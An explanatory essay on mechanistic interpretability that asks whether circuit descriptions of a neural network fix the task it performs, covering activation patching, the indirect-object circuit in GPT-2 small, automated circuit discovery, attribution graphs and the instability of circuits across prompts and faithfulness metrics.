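# Do circuit descriptions of a neural network determine what task it performs?

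## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to fix a task?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which people try to explain a trained neural network by finding the parts inside it that produce some behaviour and describing what those parts do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the work as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". The usual product is a circuit, a piece of the network that researchers hold responsible for the behaviour, ideally with an account of how it works.

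Engineers choose a neural network's design and training method, but nobody writes its procedure by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the hope that knowledge of the resulting mechanisms will help people evaluate, predict and control such systems. A researcher with a good circuit description knows which parts of a network matter and how they affect one another, but it is less clear that the researcher also knows what task the network performs or which of its outputs are mistakes.

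### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more fixed number (the bias), and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero. A neuron with two inputs x₁ and x₂ then outputs

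max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

That output is the neuron's activation, and later neurons take it as one of their inputs. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. If both weights are 1 and the bias is 0, the neuron adds its inputs, so it is easy to see why 3 and 4 give 7. It is much harder to see why a large language model, with hundreds of billions of weights, produces a given output. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the memory in which it runs. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has every instruction but no variable names, and must work out what each part of memory holds from how the rest of the program uses it.

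Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, which researchers call the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others and brings across a blend in those proportions. MLP layers, short for multi-layer perceptrons, are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

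h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Every component adds its output to a running total, so the final state is the sum of the starting values and all the components' outputs. This is why researchers can talk about one attention head's contribution, and can remove or replace it.

Single neurons are often poor units of explanation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore use features as the unit instead. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure in that space, provided its activation predicts and causally influences the presence of some concept. The definition is still unsettled. Olah found the term "surprisingly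 hard" to define, because if any function of the input counts as a feature, an arbitrary "car and cat detector" is as much a feature as a car detector.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. It sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from philosophy to distinguish the two, calling the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A researcher can locate a vehicle by measuring the network, but saying that it stands for curves, or for the Golden Gate Bridge, relates the network to something outside it.

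A network's computation forms a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation's result feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph containing some of those nodes and arrows. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or they may be features. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a single answer to a single prompt, while others look for the circuit behind a general ability. According to Barez and colleagues, this second group defines the ability by a dataset of queries that exercise it and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. These researchers mainly use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run, and observe the effect on the output.

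*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit of a network h on a task S as a causal graph whose input ranges over S and whose output equals h(S). The task S is only a set of inputs. The circuit has to match the network's own output, so if the network errs on some member of S, a perfect circuit reproduces the error. Every network has a trivial circuit that satisfies this definition, so researchers have to add further demands, such as smallness, to get anything informative.

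### Function, algorithm and task

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and returns a whole number. A researcher tests its behaviour on a stated set of inputs, the 2,500 pairs in which both numbers are below 50, and it returns the right sum each time.

A function pairs inputs with outputs and doesn't specify how the outputs are produced. Ordinary addition fits all 2,500 results. So does addition on a dial with 100 positions, where the count goes back to 0 after 99, because two numbers below 50 never add up to more than 98. The two functions differ on pairs such as 60 and 70, where ordinary addition gives 130 and the dial gives 30. The researcher can find out what the network does on the remaining 7,500 pairs by running it on them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so claims about its function over the whole range always go beyond the tests.

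Suppose the network returns 130, and the correct sum for every other pair too. Its function is addition on numbers up to 99, but it could compute that function in several ways. It might add the units, carry, and add the tens. It might count up from the first number, or look up the answer in a table of 10,000 stored sums. Each of these is an algorithm, a sequence of intermediate steps by which something computes a function. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) note in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that, for abilities in general, outputs alone don't show which algorithm is being used. We ought to be able to learn that from a circuit. The difference matters in practice because a carrying procedure extends naturally to longer numbers, while a table does not.

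Now suppose the network returns 30 for 60 and 70. That answer is wrong if the network is meant to total prices, but right if it is meant to track a dial with 100 positions, even though the weights and activations are identical in both cases. A task is therefore a function together with the inputs it should cover, what the inputs and outputs stand for, and what counts as an error. The function the network actually computes can't determine which outputs are errors, because it includes whatever the network returns.

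A task usually covers more than any list of examples. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle called hierarchical equality, in which one sees two pairs of items and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. If a child solves it with shapes and faces by a general method, we expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too, even though the original problem didn't include arrows. The paper adds that people often have only a vague and partial idea of what the task is. A dataset of queries specifies a set of inputs, but not how the task extends beyond them or where people's idea of it is vague.

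### Marr's three levels

Interpretability researchers now sort such questions using a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

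Marr illustrated his levels with a shop's cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Rules like these make addition, rather than multiplication, the right operation. At the algorithmic level, the register might use decimal digits and carrying. At the implementational level, it uses gears or transistors.

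Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators kept the "what" of Marr's computational level and dropped the "why". They ask how an investigator can tell that a device computes addition and not another function. Drawing on Marr, they answer that the investigator uses cues from the device's surroundings. Their example is a brainstem network that receives signals coding how fast the eye should move and outputs signals coding where the eye should be. An eye's position is the integral of its velocity, and theorists quickly inferred from this fact about eyes that the cells perform integration. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic about this method, since such cues are often hard to see.

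In these terms, a function is the "what" of the computational level, and a task adds the "why". Circuit work usually targets the algorithmic level, largely because there is so little left to discover at the implementational level below it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that a neural network's implementational level consists of matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, and that researchers already know essentially everything about it formally. The longer version of the paper says that every network has a "straightforward explanation", which is the full trace of its arithmetic on a given input. The trace proves that the network gives its output on that input, but it is hardly ever illuminating. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) likewise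 hold that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, by itself, as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context.

Vilas and colleagues place studies that spell out a sequence of steps at the algorithmic level, but they place automated searches that only locate the important parts at the implementation level. A subgraph alone identifies where those parts are, and it describes an algorithm only once someone says what each part does. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. Vilas and colleagues' computational level also needs a standard for correct output. In their definition of factual recall, the input is a subject and a relation (France, capital), and the correct output is whatever completes a fact in a stated domain. That list of facts is part of the problem's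 definition, whether or not the network has learned it.

### Two positions and four questions

Some researchers hold that a network's structure contains its explanation, which they have to discover. Olah and colleagues wrote that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". Their best example is a set of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. The strongest weights feeding such a neuron from an earlier, cruder curve detector lie along the shape of the curve. The researchers then set weights by hand according to their account, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would be surprising if the account were wrong. They acknowledged that many smaller weights remained unexplained. Four of their seven arguments concern which images excite the neurons, so the label "curve" depends on facts about images as well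 as on the weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this position a general form. They argue that a trained network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is good to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the network's. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) offers philosophical support. It grants that calling a voltage "1" or a hidden activation "cat" is a matter of convention, but argues that the effect of the voltage or activation on everything downstream is a physical fact, no matter who does the labelling.

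The opposing position is that a description depends on the researcher's choices, and on a task or phenomenon that someone has to characterise first. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". They point out that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, with no principled way to choose between the results. In biology, they argue, nobody asks whether the cell or the organ is the real level of explanation, and a decomposition of a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Vilas and colleagues similarly object that researchers who hope to work upwards from the smallest parts without any theory still choose which components to examine, what to disturb and which behaviours to count as responses.

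The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and they define the network's implicit explanation over a distribution of inputs, which someone has to specify. Williams and colleagues hold that experiments can count against a decomposition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a network can use different mechanisms on examples that people group under one task label. This finding supports both sides, because people chose the label but the network's structure gave them a reason to revise it.

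Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating four questions as one.

1. Is the circuit unique? For one network and one behaviour, the accepted methods might pick out a single subgraph or several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that recent work increasingly challenges the assumption of a single stable circuit. A different finding is easy to confuse with this one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares 30 separately trained networks, all with perfect accuracy on the same task, and finds that their circuits differ. That shows that behaviour does not fix the circuit, and it leaves open whether each network has just one.

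2. Is the algorithm read from the circuit unique? Two people could agree on the parts and disagree about the steps. In networks small enough to check every candidate, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found circuits with more than one interpretation. They also found networks that matched several algorithms under causal abstraction, a test of whether changes inside the network have the effects that an algorithm predicts.

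3. Is the function unique, given the algorithm? Even when the causal steps are beyond dispute, the function may depend on which physical states count as which values. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy.

4. Does the circuit, the algorithm or the function supply the standard of correctness? This is the question about 60 and 70.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Even if a network had exactly one circuit, running exactly one algorithm that computed exactly one function, we would still need something more to determine whether 30 was the wrong answer.

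## How does activation patching find a circuit, and what must be chosen first?

Researchers find most circuits by activation patching, which compares two runs of a network on inputs that differ in some chosen respect. They must first choose which inputs to compare and which change in the output to measure, and in doing so they define much of the task.

### A single patch, step by step

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate activation patching with two prompts about capital cities. The clean prompt is "The capital of France is", which a language model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The capital of Germany is", which should yield "Berlin". Researchers call the second prompt corrupted only because it lacks the fact they want to trace.

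1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, say one attention head, with the value stored in step 1. Everything after that head computes as usual from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the corrupted result towards the clean one, and repeat with the next component.

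Step 4 needs a number. A language model ends its calculation with a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". They put it on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

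Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, so the network gives "Paris" about 55 times the probability of "Berlin". In the corrupted run it is −3, so "Berlin" is about 20 times as probable as "Paris". Patching one head raises the difference to 2.5. The score is (2.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.5 / 7, or about 0.79. A patch with no effect scores 0 and a full restoration scores 1. Barez and colleagues point out that scores can go above 1 if the patched run overshoots the clean one, or below 0 if it falls below the corrupted one, and that a very small denominator can inflate them.

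If an early head passes its result to a later one, patching either of them may restore the answer, so the scores of several components can add up to much more than 1. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the head accounts for 79 per cent of the result. The score does give causal evidence, which decoding information from activations doesn't provide by itself. Millière and Buckner compare decoding to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond, which might be possible with good enough instruments even though the pond doesn't use the word.

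### Two directions, two kinds of evidence

The France example uses denoising, which copies a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. Their example is an output that depends on two components, A and B, both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

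| How the output depends on A and B | Denoising: switch A on in the corrupted run | Noising: switch A off in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | B is still off, so nothing changes and the test misses A | The behaviour breaks, so the test finds A |
| A OR B | The behaviour returns, so the test finds A | B is still on, so nothing changes and the test misses A |

Denoising therefore misses parts that only work together, and noising misses parts that duplicate each other. Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A head that relies on an earlier head resembles the AND case, and a backup head, which takes over when another head fails, resembles the OR case. Backups make important heads look less important under noising but usually don't hide them completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

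Denoising can also miss earlier parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its stored value already reflects the clean head and the clean words. Noising shows that the network needs those earlier parts as well.

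*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover a complete OR arrangement and that denoising cannot recover a complete AND. Most discovery methods rely on noising. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both. This helps, but a search that patches one component at a time can still fail. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever A and B are both on, or D and E are both on. If noising switches off only A, D and E still produce the answer. If denoising switches on only A, the answer does not return because B is still off. The same is true of B, D and E, so neither method finds any of the four. Finding them requires patching several components at once, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous.

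### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set the pattern for later work on language models. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 templates with common English first names, places and objects, and put the two names in both orders in each template. Across 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 per cent of examples.

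Patching a head normally affects everything downstream of it. To measure direct effects, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which passes the altered activation only to a chosen receiver and holds the other attention heads at their original values. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued working backwards. They identified 26 heads in seven classes and described them as carrying out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining name.

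In the order the network runs, the circuit starts at the second "John". Three duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and signal the repetition. Four induction heads also signal it, but less directly, using the output of two previous token heads, which copy information about each word to the position after it. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name mover heads counteract this copying, perhaps reducing confident mistakes.

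The last class, eight backup name mover heads, was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. This is an example in a real model of the OR case from the table above.

Evidence beyond the patching scores also supports the labels. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This supports the label "copies names" independently of the test sentences.

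They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. The first test, faithfulness, compares the average logit difference of the full model, F(M), with that of the circuit, F(C), when every head outside the circuit has a neutral value. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to look for the other half of the heads.

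The second test, completeness, asks whether circuit and model still agree after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the quantity

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the circuit omits a backup, removing the main head will ruin the circuit but leave the model working. Twenty-six heads form more than 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. The gaps stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

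The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit includes heads it doesn't need. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, removing the head as well substantially changes the logit difference. Every head passed, but some only narrowly. For example, with the name movers and negative heads removed, removing one of the backup heads lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

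The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. To test this, they put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is the best evidence in the study that the description captures something real, although Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

 

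The same sentences show that the circuit is distinct from the task. When both names repeat, a procedure that discards repeated names can't choose between them. "John" is still a mistake, because English speakers don't expect John to hand the drink to himself. Knowing what the heads do helps explain why the model errs on these sentences, but we need English usage to tell that it errs.

Wang and colleagues left much of the mechanism unexplained, including how the S-inhibition heads find the right word to attend to and why backup heads exist. They also left the MLP layers running throughout. Disabling any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but disabling all the layers after the first together pushed the logit difference to −1.1, so that the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP layers that the circuit description leaves out.

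### What the researcher decides beforehand

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several circuit studies and found a common workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset, a metric and how finely to divide the network before they start patching.

| Choice | In the indirect-object study | Does it state part of the task? |
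|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ending the sentence with the recipient's name | Yes: what the network should be doing |
| Prompt set | Fifteen templates with one-token names | Yes: which inputs count |
| Corrupted prompts | The same templates with three unrelated names | Yes: which contrast needs explaining |
| Metric | Recipient's logit minus giver's logit | Yes: the right answer and its rival |
| Replacement value | A head's average over the three-name sentences | Partly: what the circuit need not explain |
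| Size of unit | Attention heads at token positions | No |
| Cut-off | For backup heads, an effect above 2 per cent | No |

The first two entries are closely linked because nobody specifies the behaviour formally, so the dataset has to define it in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* explains that standard methods average each connection's importance over that dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that one mechanism handles all the examples.

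The choice of corrupted prompt determines which information the search can trace. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" leads to the components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version leads to those that register the language. The search can't find components that respond only to what both prompts share, so comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal a component that only registers that the answer is a country. That component does the same thing in both runs.

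The metric defines the task most explicitly, because it usually specifies the correct answer. Conmy and colleagues discuss a study of prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", in which the metric counts every two-digit ending above 17 as correct and the rest as wrong. The researchers supplied the rule that wars end after they begin. Metrics also differ in which errors they count. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small against the expected next word on indirect-object prompts and got 79.7 per cent, well below the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues got by comparing two names. The prompts may differ too, but a comparison between two names doesn't count it as an error when the model prefers a third word.

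Some researchers avoid specifying an answer by comparing the circuit's whole output with the full network's. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The circuit is then judged by how closely it matches the network's output, including its mistakes, and only the choice of prompts defines the task.

The replacement value also affects what the circuit has to explain. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on a head's usual level of activity, so Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three different names. Such an average erases which name occurred and whether it was repeated, but keeps whatever is constant across the sentences, such as their grammar and the fact that a head is outputting a name. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between names, but not how it predicts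 that a name should come next.

Unit size and cut-off determine what kind of description patching produces, though they don't specify the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) divides Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, into 234 units, each an attention head or MLP block. If individual neurons are counted instead, the models in that study have between 229,376 and 350,208 units. For cut-offs, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend weighing the performance recovered against the share of components used. They consider recovering 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

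These choices also change the results. Zhang and Nanda found different heads when they changed the corruption method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit research, notes that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

So a circuit found this way can't show, by itself, that the network's task is the one the researchers had in mind, since they supplied the task at the start. It doesn't follow that they invented the result. Nothing in the choices of Wang and colleagues dictated how the S-inhibition heads would tell later heads to avoid "John". They could have passed on the name or its position, and experiments showed that they pass on both. With each signal set to 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, the logit difference came to roughly

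2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself, and the researchers had to learn that from the network.

### Automated search and attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues did much of their work by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the KL divergence from the full network's output grows. If the growth is below a threshold τ, it permanently deletes the connection. On the task about the lengths of wars, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The user must still choose both sets of prompts, the units and τ.

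ACDC runs the network once for every connection it tests, which is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For each connection it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the slope of the metric, meaning how fast the metric changes as that value changes:

estimated effect ≈ slope × (clean value − corrupted value).

Barez and colleagues explain that the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the slopes at once. It treats the network's response as linear, so it can miss effects that depend on several parts together. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents a search method designed to account for these interactions.

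Search has become faster, but people still have to construct well-matched pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. According to *CircuitKIT*, this step is now the practical bottleneck and has kept most circuit discovery to a small set of standard tasks. The toolkit offers templates for turning ordinary question-and-answer data into such pairs.

Attribution graphs don't use a corrupted prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to explain a model's output on a single prompt. They first train a substitute for the network's MLP layers, built from features that people can often interpret and that are mostly inactive on any given input. For the prompt under study, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the original's output exactly. Without those corrections, their largest substitute for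 an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

People use their knowledge of the task again when they read the graph. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merge them into one node because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. That is a judgement about what matters in an acronym, and none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. They also leave out parts that they consider necessary but boring, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem.

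Ameisen and colleagues treat a finished graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original network. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

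The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the network attends where it does. For example, Haiku correctly answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces that answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

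## Does each task have its own circuit?

Tasks and circuits do not always match one to one. Networks often handle differently worded versions of a task with different connections, and they often use the same parts for tasks that people think of as separate. This is easy to overlook because researchers tend to name a circuit after the task on which they found it, as with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

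### One task in different words

Wang and colleagues inferred a procedure from the indirect-object circuit that should fail when both names repeat, yet GPT-2 small got most such sentences right in their tests. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit by itself on such sentences. In one set they inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, and in another they inserted two such remarks. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary" over 200 prompts of each kind.

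| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra sentence about Mary | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Two extra sentences about Mary | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the new sentences, the circuit does better at the task than the network it is meant to explain. This happens because the test replaces all activity outside the circuit with averages. The original prompts repeated only John's name, so the circuit's repetition detectors take their input only from the second "John". They therefore can't detect that "Mary" repeats too, and the circuit always suppresses "John". The full network doesn't have this restriction, and one of its S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names. The circuit therefore gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the network.

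Nainani and colleagues repeated the circuit search on the new sentences and found every head of the original circuit, with some added connections from the extra words. The new circuits shared 92 per cent of their connections with the original for the first kind of sentence and 85 per cent for the second.

Even when the heads stay the same, the information passing between them can change. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. Their method works backwards from an attention head to the few signals from earlier components that made it attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name comes first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they cluster by the prompt's wording instead.

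In both GPT-2 clusters, the same name mover head copies the answer, but it receives different signals. If the sentence opens with "Jack and Kelly" and Jack then gives something away, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. If the recipient comes first, that mark doesn't identify the right name, and the name mover head relies on broader cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them only suggestive. The researchers also found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, which used the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese but partly different signals.

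The connections themselves can differ much more than this. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject–verb agreement, where "The books on the table" calls for a plural verb. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. They then compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but very little between them. Different templates also produced different circuits for indirect-object prompts and prompts about the dates of wars.

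A task can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for one may be unattainable. This matters for controlling a model by adjusting a circuit. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another sentence, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state an instruction with prompts that give examples. On average, 73 per cent of the attention heads it identifies as representing a task are the same for both styles, and they produce the same outputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports 136 comparisons between variants of a task. The median overlap in connections was 0.54 where each variant's circuit worked on the other variant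 and 0.45 where neither did. Because the gap is small, counting shared connections is a poor way to tell whether one circuit can stand in for another.

### How much of the variation is noise?

A circuit can also change when the task and its wording stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the circuit search on each sample. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

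When Méloux and colleagues reworded the prompts, the average overlap was higher, at 0.799. This seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between groups of templates on the subject–verb task. But Méloux and colleagues didn't reword the prompts for that task, and they averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual sentences.

Some of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect by patching it on every input. The effect of a typical connection varied from input to input by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching, the fast estimate that most searches use, the variation was larger and often exceeded the average. Wu and colleagues reduced the instability caused by estimation. They move the input in small steps from corrupted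 to clean and multiply the metric's slope at each step by the activation's actual change, whereas the standard method assumes equal changes at every step. When they drew new samples, their circuits were at least as stable as the standard method's, but different templates still gave different circuits.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On the task about the dates of wars, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. One version returned a circuit of 10 connections and another returned a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the first disagreed with the full model on 20 per cent of prompts and the second on 19 per cent, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either.

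Méloux and colleagues note that the results could be unstable because several circuits fit equally well, but also because of too little data or crude estimates, which researchers can address with more data and better estimation methods. The instability therefore doesn't establish that the network has no single correct circuit for this task.

### Choices that change the task

More data would not settle every disagreement, because some testing choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing a faithfulness test, including whether to replace whole components or single connections and what values to put in their place. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. The indirect-object circuit, which scored 87 per cent in the original test,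 scored above 100 per cent under some combinations of these choices and below zero under others.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, both averages are 2.5 and the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, the circuit scores (75 + 200) / 2, or 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Calculating the percentages first gave a much higher score on the real data too.

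Even when we know a network's whole algorithm, we can't tell which circuit is right until we decide what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program that a person wrote. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information about position to an attention head, and this information is the same for every string of a given length. If we replace the connection's value with its value on another string of the same length, the output doesn't change, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. If we replace the value with zero, the position information is lost, so the circuit does need it. We therefore have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. Once Miller and colleagues matched the replacement value to the circuit they were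 looking for, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

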